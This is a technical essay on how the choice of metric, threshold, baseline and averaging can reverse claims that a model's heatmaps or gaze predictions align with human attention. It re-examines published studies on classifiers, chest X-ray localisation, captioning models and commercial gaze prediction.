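The claim that one model's attention is "more human-like" than another's is too vague to test. Christian and colleagues found that LSTM models were better than Transformer models at matching where people looked, but not at matching how concentrated their gaze was. They also measured how much attention changed with the task by correlating the maps for the same image in two tasks. The correlation was 0.66 for people, 0.75 and 0.77 for the LSTM models, and 0.34 and 0.35 for the Transformers. The LSTM models were closer to the human figure, although their attention changed less than people's and the Transformers' changed more. But the human figure compares group averages,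 and averaging raises the correlation by cancelling out individual variation, so one person's attention might change as much as the Transformers' did.

A claim with several parts is easier to overturn. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalysed one study in 3,072 defensible ways, and only six reproduced all four of its original outcomes. "LSTM models match people better in both tasks and with both image encoders" combines four claims, and a researcher should test each separately.

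### Matching metrics to questions

The table lists the scores of the two maps in the running example. Lower scores are better for KL, earth mover's distance, average surface distance and both versions of the Hausdorff distance, and higher scores are better for the rest.

| Question | Metric | Map A | Map B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the map highlight anything irrelevant? | Precision, energy share | 1.00 | 0.40 | A |
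| | Specificity | 1.00 | 0.97 | A |
| Did it miss anything? | Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | B |
| How closely do the map and the evidence coincide? | IoU | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| | Dice | 0.67 | 0.57 | A |
| | MCC, Pearson, Spearman | 0.70 | 0.62 | A |
| | NSS | 4.9 | 4.4 | A |
| | SIM | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| | Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.97 | A |
| Does evidence rank above background? | AUC, balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.98 | B |
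| How well does the map predict the evidence as a probability? | KL | 15.0 | 0.9 | B |
| | Information gain (bits) | −16.0 | 4.3 | B |
| How far apart are the map and the evidence? | Hausdorff distance | 10.0 | 5.8 | B |
| | 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance | 10.0 | 5.4 | B |
| | Earth mover's distance | 5.0 | about 3 | B |
| Do the outlines coincide? | Average surface distance | 2.3 | 4.1 | A |
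| | Normalised surface distance, tolerance 2 | 0.70 | 0.14 | A |
| | Normalised surface distance, tolerance 6 | 0.83 | 1.00 | B |
| | Boundary IoU | 0.46 | 0.03 | A |
| Is the peak on the evidence? | Pointing game | 1 | 0 or 1 | A or tie |

"A is more aligned" and "B is more aligned" both have plenty of support, but narrower claims have clear answers. Precision and the energy share measure reliance on the background, and both show that A's model relies on it less. B's perfect recall doesn't contradict this, because a map can miss half the evidence without highlighting any background. Recall measures how much evidence a model overlooks, and it shows that B's model overlooks less. The claim that A's model uses the same evidence as the person, more than B's does, needs both precision and recall, which rank the models differently. IoU would favour A's model, but only by fixing how much each kind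 of error counts.

Dropping metrics is risky because a researcher can always find a reason to drop an inconvenient one. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), on multiverse analysis in the social sciences, therefore argues that researchers must explicitly justify every exclusion. It also notes that many choices are software defaults rather than deliberate decisions. For example, a researcher might pool pixels across images only because a library does so.

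### Why several metrics can count as one check

A leads in eleven rows of the table and B in eight, but these totals mean little because several metrics are redundant. IoU and Dice always rank two maps of the same image in the same order, as do KL and information gain, and so do Pearson correlation and NSS when the reference is a region. Removing one metric from each pair leaves A ahead in nine rows and B in seven, while adding more metrics nearly identical to recall would put B ahead overall.

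The same problem arises when different metrics leave out the same feature of a map. Precision, recall, IoU and the MCC don't measure how far a misplaced pixel is from the evidence, so a model scoring highest on all four is no evidence about whether it would also score highest on a distance-based metric. AUC and Spearman correlation both depend only on the rank order of a map's pixel values. If two models' maps differ only in how concentrated they are, adding AUC to a study that already reports Spearman correlation can't reveal the difference.

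Some researchers look for redundancy in the results instead. *DocXEval* (2026) correlates the rankings that different metrics give to explanation methods, and treats a high correlation as a sign that one metric may be redundant. This can reveal overlaps that aren't obvious from the formulas, but the correlation depends on which methods are compared. Two quite different metrics will agree if one method is much better than the rest in every respect.

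Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend combining metrics from different families, and for segmentation they usually pair an overlap score with a boundary score. They reached these recommendations by consensus, requiring more than 75% agreement among the experts. They relied on consensus because they knew of no way to measure whether one set of metrics is better than another.

Individual metrics are easier to test. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) degrades explanations on purpose and counts how often a metric ranks the intact version higher. One metric did so 96% of the time when the degraded version contained heavy noise, but only 35% of the time, worse than chance, when its values were shuffled. These metrics did not measure agreement with people, but the test is easy to adapt. The evidence region in the running example is 20 pixels wide, so shifting it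 sideways by 20 pixels and shifting it by 50 both give an IoU of 0. IoU therefore fails the test if the claim is about how far the model's attention is from the person's.

### Thresholds and common scales

The narrow Gaussian heatmap has a higher IoU than the wide one at thresholds below about 50% of the maximum and a lower IoU above that. A researcher who tried only thresholds from 10% to 40% would report that the narrow map scored higher at every threshold.

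The share of versions of the analysis that support a claim depends on which versions the researcher includes. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their measure counts near-identical versions separately and leaves out any version that no agent proposed. They also report the effect of each choice separately. In one study, the conclusion held in 58% of the versions that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another. For thresholds, reporting where the models' order switches is more informative than reporting the share of thresholds at which each model ranks first.

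A choice that raises every model's score by the same amount can't change a ranking. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, therefore separate the average change in scores from how much the change differs between models. They compared how speech models and acoustic measurements arrange the vowels of 15 languages. The gap between two types of model was 0.055. It changed by 0.146 on average when they compared different vowels while keeping the number fixed, but by only 0.005 when they changed the number of vowels. A study of heatmaps should also vary the equivalent choices, which are the images and the kind of human reference.

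Scores from different metrics are easier to compare on a common scale:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (human ceiling − baseline)

In Bylinskii and colleagues' data, a single observer scores about 0.3 on NSS, 0.2 on Pearson correlation, 0.1 on AUC and −0.1 on SIM, on a scale where the centre blob scores 0 and their estimate for infinitely many observers scores 1. The negative SIM score means that the single observer does worse than the centre blob on that metric.

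### What counts as a reversal

The rule depends on the kind of claim:

- **"This model is aligned"** reverses if the model falls to or below the baseline under one of the retained metrics.
- **"A is more aligned than B"** reverses if B leads under one of them by more than chance variation between images would explain.
- **"Alignment falls as accuracy rises"** reverses if the correlation between accuracy and agreement becomes positive.
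- **"The model is as close to people as people are to each other"** reverses if the model falls clearly below the human ceiling.

A reversal under one metric is enough to count against a conclusion if that metric measures what the claim says, because authors rarely mention in an abstract that a claim holds only for IoU. The researcher should also set the smallest difference in scores that matters. Reinke and colleagues give the example of two algorithms that score 0.9543 and 0.9542. The algorithms get different ranks, but the difference has no practical meaning, and a reversal of it would have none either.

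### Averaging over images

The way a researcher averages can reverse a result by itself. Suppose two models have these mean IoUs on 90 films of enlarged hearts and 10 films of lung nodules:

| | Enlarged hearts | Nodules | Mean over films | Mean over findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Model 1 has the better mean over films in this collection, and Model 2 has the better mean over findings. The mean over films suits a claim about a hospital that sees this mix of patients, while the mean over findings suits a claim about chest disease in general. The mean over findings is much noisier, though, because there are only 10 nodule films. Pooling the pixels of all films would favour Model 1 even more, because hearts are larger than nodules.

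A large object can also hide errors on smaller ones in the same image. Suppose a scan contains one lesion of 1,000 pixels and three of 20 pixels each. One map covers the large lesion exactly and misses the small ones, for an IoU of 0.94. Another covers all three small lesions and 70% of the large one, for an IoU of 0.72. Counting detected lesions reverses the order, since the first map detects one of the four and the second detects all of them. If the claim is that a model detects the same lesions as a radiologist, this count is the better measure.

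Images with no evidence, such as films of healthy patients, need a separate scoring rule. If the model's map is also blank, IoU is zero divided by zero, and if the map highlights even one pixel, IoU is 0. Suppose 20 of 100 films show no disease. One model averages 0.50 on the other 80 and leaves all 20 healthy films blank, while another averages 0.55 on the same 80 but highlights something on every film. Leaving out the healthy films puts the second model ahead, 0.55 to 0.50. Counting a correct blank as 1 puts the first ahead, 0.60 to 0.44. This comparison requires a threshold on an absolute scale, because no map is blank when the threshold is a fraction of each map's maximum. Reporting the healthy films separately shows both how well the model finds the right evidence and how often it highlights evidence where there is none.

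### Comparing rankings

*Kendall's tau* measures how similar two rankings of the same models are. If both rankings put *C* pairs of models in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders, and there are *n* models, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. *Saliency-Bench* compares six heatmap methods on VGG-19, which makes 15 pairs. IoU and the pointing game put eight pairs in the same order and seven in opposite orders, so tau is only 0.07. But tau describes the whole ranking, and a claim often concerns only the top of it. RISE comes first under both metrics, so a claim that RISE is best would survive the change of metric.

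For Christian and colleagues' models, the average tau between pairs of metrics is 0.87, so two metrics order about 94% of model pairs the same way, on average. Their ordering of the decoders also holds when each model's map is blurred by the amount that suits it best. Researchers can compare more than two rankings at once with Kendall's coefficient of concordance. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) mentions that earlier work used it to find which eye-movement metrics rank models alike.

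A ranking can also depend on which images are in the test set. The *bootstrap* estimates how much by repeatedly drawing a new set of the same size from the test images, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the scores. After about a thousand draws, the researcher counts how often each model leads. Suppose one model leads another by 0.02 IoU over 200 images, and the difference varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.20. The first model would lead in about 92% of the draws, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.01 to 0.05. If a second metric gave the opposite order with an equally weak lead, chance could explain the disagreement.

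Each draw should use the same images for every model and metric, so that the differences stay comparable. If some patients have several scans, the researcher should draw patients rather than scans, because scans of one patient resemble each other. For a claim about people in general, the researcher should also draw participants. These draws do not test whether the metric is well chosen, since a bad metric can rank the models in the same wrong order every time.

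### How the configuration changes the result

Karagoz and colleagues ran the most systematic test of how these choices interact for heatmaps. They profiled maps from 15 explanation methods and chose four methods whose maps differed in shape: Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM (which multiplies Grad-CAM by a fine-grained gradient map), Integrated Gradients and plain gradient maps. They trained one network for each of four datasets and compared its maps with four references made from the same annotation: the region, its boundary, a bounding box and a point.

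The five families of metrics were IoU, the pointing game, the energy share, the share of energy outside the evidence, and the Hausdorff distance. Each had a soft form, computed on the raw heatmap, and a hard form, computed after highlighting the top 10% of pixels. Karagoz and colleagues left the outside share out of the rankings because it is always one minus the energy share. They put the other four on a common scale, averaged them to rank the four references for each explanation method, and compared the soft ranking with the hard one.

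| Dataset | Annotated test cases | Kendall's tau, soft against hard | Methods whose leading reference changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes | 140 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Brain MRI (BRISC2025) | 1,000 | 0.42 | 25% |
| 3D shapes | 210 | 0.42 | 50% |
| Chest CT (MosMed) | 50 | −0.17 | 75% |

With four methods, 25% means one method. Each ranking has only four entries, so swapping two neighbours lowers that method's tau by a third. On the chest scans, the order for Guided Grad-CAM reversed completely, from (box, region, boundary, point) to (point, boundary, region, box). The single change on the brain scans is much less striking. Grad-CAM's leading reference switched from the box to the region, but their hard scores were nearly tied, at 1.206 and 1.212.

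For each reference, the published scores of the four methods add up to zero, so they measure how well a method does relative to the other three. A method's leading reference therefore isn't necessarily the one it matches most closely, and replacing one of the other methods could change it.

The four metrics also provide fewer than four independent checks. When every map highlights 10% of the pixels, IoU and the hard energy share depend only on how many of those pixels are evidence, so they rank maps of the same image identically. The soft pointing game is the energy share with every value raised to a power. The soft Hausdorff distance is an average in one direction, while the hard version is the largest distance in either direction. The soft and hard rankings therefore differ in their formulas as well as in the use of a threshold.

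Karagoz and colleagues drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and report that the results were consistent. However, they publish intervals only for the soft scores, and they report how often a reference stayed in the top two, not how often it stayed first. On the chest scans, one selected reference stayed in the top two in only 65% of the samples. With 50 scans and no intervals for the hard scores, it is unclear how much of the tau of −0.17 is noise.

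They also varied the share of highlighted pixels from 1% to 100%. The Hausdorff distance was the most sensitive to this change and the pointing game the least, with IoU and the energy share in between. They call a score stable once it is close to its value at 100%, where every map highlights the whole image, so many of the stable ranges begin at 75% or 90%, far above any threshold a researcher would use to locate evidence.

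The study compares pairings of explanation method and reference for one network per dataset. It is good evidence that scores depend on the configuration, but it doesn't show that a claim about a model can reverse, because it doesn't compare how close different models are to people. The closest result to a reversal is that the best explanation method changes with the metric. Averaged over the four references, Integrated Gradients has the best soft score on the 3D shapes and the worst hard score. On the brain scans, Guided Grad-CAM has the best soft score and Grad-CAM has the best hard score. A researcher who recommended the method that best matched the annotations would therefore recommend a different one depending on which score they used.

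### Many metrics or one chosen in advance

The more metrics a researcher computes, the easier it is to find a favourable one. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of whether language models repeat their own rankings, scored the same 100 repetitions in three ways. The whole ranking was identical in 78% of repetitions, the top item was the same in 95%, and 98.6% of all item pairs kept their order. Only the first measure had a pass mark, which the researchers had set at 99% in advance, and the models clearly failed it. If the researchers had chosen a measure after seeing the results, they could have called the models nearly stable.

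*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, describes a comparison in which one training method had the best validation accuracy and another reached the highest reward. It advises declaring the metric before the comparison and reporting every metric for every method. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) similarly recommends one primary metric tied to the main claim and a few secondary ones, reported whether or not they favor the proposed method.

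Committing to a metric in advance prevents a researcher from choosing the one with the most favorable result afterwards, but the metric may still be wrong for the task. A researcher who commits to Dice for lung nodules will report a score that mostly reflects how small the nodules are. Secondary metrics can reveal this problem if they capture what the primary metric misses.

Using too many metrics can make a sound conclusion appear to fail. If ten independent metrics each had a 10% chance of putting two models in the wrong order through noise alone, at least one would do so about 65% of the time. Counting a reversal only when it exceeds chance variation reduces these false alarms, as does dropping irrelevant metrics before the test.

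Karagoz and colleagues suggest matching the metric to the shape of the map, with overlap scores for compact maps and point or energy scores for diffuse ones. Maier-Hein and colleagues argue that the choice should depend only on the problem, not on how the algorithm works. The second rule is safer for comparing models with people. If researchers score Grad-CAM maps with IoU because they are compact and gradient maps with the energy share because they are scattered, the two scores aren't comparable, and each method has the metric that suits it best. The shape of a map still helps predict which metrics will disagree, and so which ones to include in the test.

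## Published claims examined under other metrics

The claims below come from five lines of work published between 2021 and 2026. A claim counts as *held* or *reversed when tested* if someone has published scores for it under another defensible metric, baseline or correction. It counts as *open to reversal* if nobody has published such scores but the formulas allow a different result, and as *untested* if there is no evidence either way. The worked examples show what a formula allows. They are not re-analyses of anyone's data.

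### More accurate classifiers match people's clicks less well

Fel and colleagues claimed in 2022 that there is a trade-off between a network's accuracy and how well it matches people. They used plain gradient maps because these could be computed for all 84 networks without tuning. They divided each network's Spearman correlation with people's clicks by 0.66, the average correlation between click maps from random halves of the participants. Without that division, the correlation is about 0.25 for DenseNet121, the best match, and 0.15 for ConvNeXt, the most accurate network. The trade-off applies to networks more accurate than DenseNet121, since some less accurate ones also match people poorly.

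Spearman correlation counts the order of every pixel equally, which matters at scores this low. Suppose a human map has no ties, and a network's map picks out the same top share *p* of the pixels but orders pixels randomly both within that share and outside it. Its expected Spearman correlation is 3*p*(1 − *p*). For the top 5% of pixels this is 0.14, or 22% of the human level, which is ConvNeXt's score. For the top 10% it is 0.27, or 41%, which is higher than any of the 84 networks scored. If the map showed only which half of the pixels people clicked more, its expected correlation would be 0.75, which exceeds the human level.

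A network could therefore locate the most-clicked pixels perfectly and still have a much lower rank correlation than one that locates only roughly where people click. Precision at the top 5% of pixels would reverse that order. No published result shows that ConvNeXt's maps fit this pattern, and the numbers would change if the click maps contain many tied values. But if accurate networks have noisier gradients in the background, their rank correlations would fall even if they relied on the same parts of the object.

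The best evidence for the trade-off comes from an experiment that didn't use model heatmaps. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people 200 pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible against noise, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. The more accurate networks again categorised these pictures less like people did. That result can't be an artefact of gradient maps or rank correlation, but it concerns how people and networks use the visible features rather than where they look for them.

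The low level of agreement is less certain than the trend. Linsley and colleagues had earlier also used rank correlation, but compared people's click maps with a network's attention maps instead of its gradients. They reported that the network, trained only to recognise objects, explained 63% of the variability in the click maps. The two percentages may not be on the same scale, so the difference can't be attributed to the type of map alone. Still, "at most 38% aligned" describes gradient maps, not networks in general.

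Both teams also found that the trade-off is avoidable. When Linsley and colleagues added click maps to the training objective, the explained share rose to 88% and recognition improved. Fel and colleagues trained four networks in a similar way, and these became more accurate and better aligned. The gain in alignment is unsurprising, since they trained the networks' gradient maps to match clicks and then scored gradient maps against clicks.

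Later work has mostly reused the original metric. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) follows Fel and colleagues' protocol for newer classifiers built on a pretrained image compressor. It measures how the output changes with the compressed code, so that the compressor's gradients don't dominate. The resulting maps are of a different kind from those behind the 2022 plot, so the new scores can't simply be added to it.

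The click-map trend has therefore not been tested under another agreement metric and could reverse under one. The similar trend in how networks categorise partly hidden pictures doesn't depend on the metric used for the click maps.

### Explanation maps fall short of radiologists on chest X-rays

Saporta and colleagues used two metrics from the start, and on average Grad-CAM did worse than radiologists on both. They also concluded that the gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

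The radiologists' own score also depends on the metric. Qiu measured the outlines in the same dataset and found that the benchmark radiologists drew smaller regions than the radiologists who provided the reference, with a median of 68% of the area. An outline of that size entirely inside the reference would have an IoU of only 0.68, even though the two groups agreed on the location. The hit rate has no such limit, so the radiologists are easier to beat on IoU. This may partly explain why Grad-CAM outperformed them on IoU for consolidation.

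In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) used the same films and evaluation code with a newer network, EfficientNetV2-S. The table compares the network's Grad-CAM hit rates with the radiologists' rates from the original study.

| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Support devices | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
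| Lung lesion | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Atelectasis | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Lung opacity | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Oedema | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Consolidation | 0.51 | 0.52 | −0.01 |

The size of a finding explains only part of the pattern. The gap is almost as large for an enlarged heart, one of the biggest findings, as for a lung lesion, one of the smallest. It nearly disappears for consolidation and lung opacity, mainly because the radiologists themselves often missed the reference region. Wienholt and colleagues point out that people outline the whole heart, while heatmaps tend to highlight only the edges that most affect the network's output. The estimates for rare findings are rough, with a 95% interval for lung lesions from 0 to 0.44.

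The network also matters. For enlargement of the cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest, the original study's Grad-CAM maps had a hit rate of 82%, 14 points below the radiologists. The average gap across nine findings was 20 points. With the newer network, the gap for the same finding was 57 points, larger than the average of 41. The metric and the films were the same. Retraining the same network can also change the score. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports that the IoU between the heatmaps and the experts' regions varied substantially across five runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

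#### A position control

A map can also score well because findings tend to occur in the same place on every film. Qiu tested this by turning each map into a box and comparing it with three boxes of the same size, placed at a shifted position, a random position and the centre of the image. The table counts the findings for which the original box reliably beat the best of these three, using two measures of overlap. The denominators differ because Qiu left out findings for which a moved box scored close to the maximum.

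| | IoU | Share of the box inside the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Radiologists, with the two groups' roles swapped | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Class activation mapping | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 10 | 2 of 8 |

The radiologists did better than both heatmap methods in every comparison, but the size of their lead depends on the metric and on which group of radiologists is the reference. On the second measure, Grad-CAM averaged 0.598, slightly below the 0.606 for the moved boxes. Without that comparison, a reader might have taken 0.598 for moderate success.

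#### Rankings of newer methods on the same films

MedicalPatchNet cuts each X-ray into 64 patches, classifies each patch separately and averages the results. The patch scores therefore serve as the model map. Wienholt and colleagues report that it localises disease better than Grad-CAM and its variants. The mean hit rate supports this, at 0.485 against 0.376 for Grad-CAM, but IoU supports it only if cases scored as zero are included.

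| Mean IoU | MedicalPatchNet, scaled | MedicalPatchNet, raw | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Including false alarms and blank maps | 0.069 | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| Only films with the finding and a highlighted region | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.238 |

The "scaled" version multiplies each patch score by the predicted probability of disease, which fades the map on films where that probability is low. False alarms and blank maps on diseased films have an IoU of zero, so dividing the first row by the second roughly estimates how often each method avoided them. The result is 41% for the scaled version and 23% for Grad-CAM++. MedicalPatchNet seems to lead because it produces fewer false alarms. Where both methods highlight something on a diseased film, Grad-CAM++ overlaps the radiologists' outline better. Wienholt and colleagues prefer the wider average because false alarms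 matter in a clinic. That is reasonable, but the wider average measures something different from how well a map covers the disease.

Qiu found another reversal on these films. PACE trailed class activation mapping by 0.056 when both used the same threshold, but led by a non-significant 0.013 when their boxes were similar in size.

Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, tested general-purpose models that produce no heatmap. They laid an 8 by 8 grid over each film, named a disease and asked the model for the cell where it was most prominent. An answer counted as a hit if at least half of the cell lay inside the radiologists' outline. GPT-5's hit rate averaged 49.7% and that of a 2024 version of GPT-4 39.1%, compared with 59.9% for Saporta and colleagues' network, 80.1% for radiologists and 11.9% for random choices. These figures are more than a year old.

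The models' ranking depended on the finding. GPT-4 did better than GPT-5 on an enlarged heart (89% to 72%), and both did better than the heatmap network on an enlarged cardiomediastinum. For an enlarged heart, GPT-4 consistently chose cells in the middle, where the heart is. It often chose the middle for oedema too, although oedema is usually spread across the lungs, and it did much worse than GPT-5 on that finding. A hit rate for one central finding is therefore weak evidence of whether a model used the film.

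The hit rate also treats all misses alike. A radiologist who reviewed the errors judged that 6% of GPT-5's answers were in anatomically implausible places, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. A distance score would probably widen GPT-5's lead.

The claim that explanation maps are worse than radiologists on average held under both original metrics, with a newer network and against moved boxes. It did not hold for every finding, since the maps did better than radiologists on consolidation. The relation between the size of a finding and the gap between maps and radiologists did not hold up well with the newer network.

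### Decoder type drives the gaze alignment of captioning models

Christian and colleagues built their four models by pairing each of two image encoders, a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT), with each of two text decoders, an LSTM and a Transformer. All four had the same training data, vocabulary and training settings. The human data came from 49 people. Some described each of 200 photographs, and the others said what a person in the photograph was paying attention to (the social task). The main result was that the LSTM decoders matched human gaze better than the Transformer decoders did. The choice of decoder explained 43% of the variance in alignment, compared with 9% for the choice of encoder.

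The decoder result held up in an unusually thorough check, in which the LSTM scored better in all 20 comparisons across five more metrics, two encoders and two tasks. However, the LSTM maps were almost uniform, with an entropy of about 0.999 (1 means equal attention everywhere), compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for people.

#### Which metrics depend on how diffuse a map is

Adding the same amount to every patch makes a map more uniform but leaves its Spearman correlation, Pearson correlation, NSS, AUC and shuffled AUC unchanged. So the main Spearman result and 16 of the 20 comparisons could not have detected this kind of diffuseness.

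The remaining metric, histogram intersection (SIM), depends on how diffuse a map is but doesn't always penalise diffuseness. Suppose people's attention is spread evenly over 50 of the 196 patches. A uniform map has a SIM of 0.26. A second map puts half its weight on five of the 50 patches and spreads the rest evenly over the other 191. Its peaks are all in the right place, but its SIM is only 0.22, because any weight above the human map's at a given patch doesn't count towards the score. The peaked map's Pearson correlation is 0.28, compared with zero for the uniform one. The LSTM's wins on SIM therefore don't show that its attention is spread like people's.

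KL and information gain would have been a harder test. An entropy of 0.999 means that patch weights typically differ from the average by only about 10%. Even if every fixation landed on patches weighted 20% above average, the information gain over a uniform map would be only 0.26 bits per fixation. A Transformer map could score higher than that, or much lower if it gave almost no weight to places where people looked. Christian and colleagues did not report either metric, so how the maps would rank under them is unknown.

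They suggest that diffuse maps might do well because people explore a new picture before deciding what to describe, and a broad map may account for more of those exploratory looks.

#### After correction for the centre

The table gives Spearman scores as a percentage of human agreement, before and after removing what a centre map explains.

| | Social task, raw | Social task, corrected | Description, raw | Description, corrected |
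|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 89 | 68 | 89 | 54 |
| ViT-LSTM | 81 | 66 | 83 | 63 |
| CNN-Transformer | 74 | 54 | 61 | 48 |
| ViT-Transformer | 57 | 52 | 48 | 36 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Centre map | 74 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Outlines of the people in the picture | 98 | 92 | 80 | 72 |

A map that ignored the picture scored higher than all four trained models on the description task, and marking every person outscored them on the social task. An alignment of 89% is much less impressive compared with those two baselines.

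After correction, the LSTM still beat the Transformer in all four pairings, but the difference was no longer significant with the CNN encoder on the description task (*p* = 0.055). The CNN encoder had led the ViT by 6 to 17 percentage points before correction. Afterwards it led by about two points on the social task, but trailed by nine on the description task with an LSTM decoder. Christian and colleagues report no significance test for that reversal. The reversal probably occurred because the CNN-LSTM maps resembled the centre map more closely than the ViT-LSTM maps did (correlations of 0.55 and 0.41).

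The correction also affects a comparison with Molmo, a pretrained model with about 7 billion parameters. Christian and colleagues describe their best model, which has about 63 million parameters, as comparably aligned. That is fair on the raw scores, but Molmo leads by 10 points on the social task and 35 on the description task after the correction.

The comparison of decoder types is also a comparison of sizes, because the Transformer decoders had four layers and more parameters than the one-layer LSTM. When Christian and colleagues used the same maps to predict brain activity from a separate experiment, the encoder mattered but the decoder had no overall effect (*p* = 0.86). That analysis fitted a separate weight to each patch, so a map could predict brain activity well without resembling gaze.

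The paper's claim that LSTM decoders are better at matching where people look held up when tested. Its claim that CNN encoders are also better at this was reversed for one decoder on one task. The paper's own measure of concentration reversed its broader claim that LSTM attention is more human-like.

### Training on human attention makes a vision transformer's attention human-like

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* reports that a vision transformer's attention came closer to people's after training on mouse-movement maps from the Salicon dataset. The training changed only the attention weights, about a third of the model's parameters. The goals were to reduce the KL divergence between the model's attention map and the human one, and to keep the model's final summary of each image the same.

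The trained model beat the original on Pearson correlation, NSS, AUC, KL and SIM. It also beat a control model trained on human maps that belonged to other pictures. A model trained on shuffled maps still learns that people tend to look near the middle, so centre bias alone can't explain the trained model's lead over the control.

The five metrics provide fewer than five independent checks. KL was part of the training objective, so a better KL score shows that the training worked and carried over to new pictures. Pearson correlation and NSS largely duplicate each other. The study also lacks a human ceiling for the scores, so readers can't tell how close the model comes to matching people.

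Its measurements of specific habits are more informative about that.

| | Original | Shuffled control | Trained | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the map (bits) | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 | 14.99 |
| Extra attention to living things | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Extra attention to small objects | −0.007 | −0.000 | 0.009 | 0.030 |

A uniform map of this size has an entropy of 15.61 bits. The trained model's attention was as spread out as a map covering 85% of the picture evenly. The equivalent figure was 87% before training and 65% for people. Training closed about a tenth of the gap between the model and people in entropy, and a seventh of the gap in attention to living things. The change for small objects was larger and reversed the original bias, although the shuffled control accounted for about two-fifths of that change. The paper states that the model remains well short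 of human levels.

Training pushed the model to produce the same final summary of each image while its attention map changed, and the paper presents the unchanged accuracy as a benefit. But if the map can move towards human gaze without affecting the output much, it may be a poor guide to the evidence behind that output. The paper instead describes attention as an adjustable filter in front of stored knowledge. Deleting the newly highlighted regions and checking how the output changes would help to decide between these explanations.

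The same procedure made a ResNet-50 worse on all five metrics, with Pearson correlation falling from 0.39 to 0.11 and KL rising from 0.90 to 1.86, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the metric. The paper infers that the transformer's separate attention weights make it uniquely suited to this training, but the support for this explanation is weaker. The ResNet used Grad-CAM maps, a lower learning rate and a much smaller weight on the human data, and training worsened the quantity it was meant to improve. That could mean the training was badly set up for this network.

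The claim that training brought the transformer's map closer to people's held when tested. "Human-like" is too strong for its concentration, which barely changed.

### Commercial models that predict where people look

Researchers can also ask a general-purpose model where people would look. The resulting map predicts gaze and doesn't show what the model itself attended to, so it suits eye-movement metrics better than a Grad-CAM map does. But it is less useful for judging whether the model and people use the same evidence.

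In *UIGaze*, Song, Lee and Seo (2026) gave nine models 1,980 screenshots of websites, apps, desktop programs and posters. Each model listed 30 to 50 points where people would look, and the researchers blurred these into a heatmap. The human reference came from the gaze of 62 people over seven seconds. The table gives the scores of the six best models, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Pearson | SIM | KL (lower is better) |
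|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 (1) | 0.503 (1) | 1.345 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.344 (2) | 0.468 (2) | 1.670 (4) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.337 (3) | 0.466 (3) | 1.612 (3) |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.295 (4) | 0.424 (6) | 2.214 (6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.289 (5) | 0.453 (4) | 1.600 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.279 (6) | 0.436 (5) | 1.924 (5) |

GPT-5.4 ranks first on every metric, and two Gemini models and UI-TARS 1.5 always take the last three places, but the order of the models in between changes. Kendall's tau between the rankings is 0.89 for Pearson correlation and SIM, and 0.72 for Pearson correlation and KL. Song and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.6 as the runner-up, but it ranks fourth on KL. Some models' scores are very close, such as 1.600 and 1.612, and Song and colleagues report no test of these differences.

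Which model ranks first also depends on the viewing time. For the first second of gaze, Claude Opus 4.6 has a higher Pearson correlation than GPT-5.4 (0.227 versus 0.217).

Without a centre baseline, it is hard to say how good even the best scores are. On Bylinskii and colleagues' photographs, a centre blob scored slightly worse than GPT-5.4 does here on Pearson correlation and SIM, and slightly better on KL. Those scores are close enough that the comparison is needed, but GPT-5.4 would not necessarily lose to a centre blob on screenshots, which may have a weaker centre bias.

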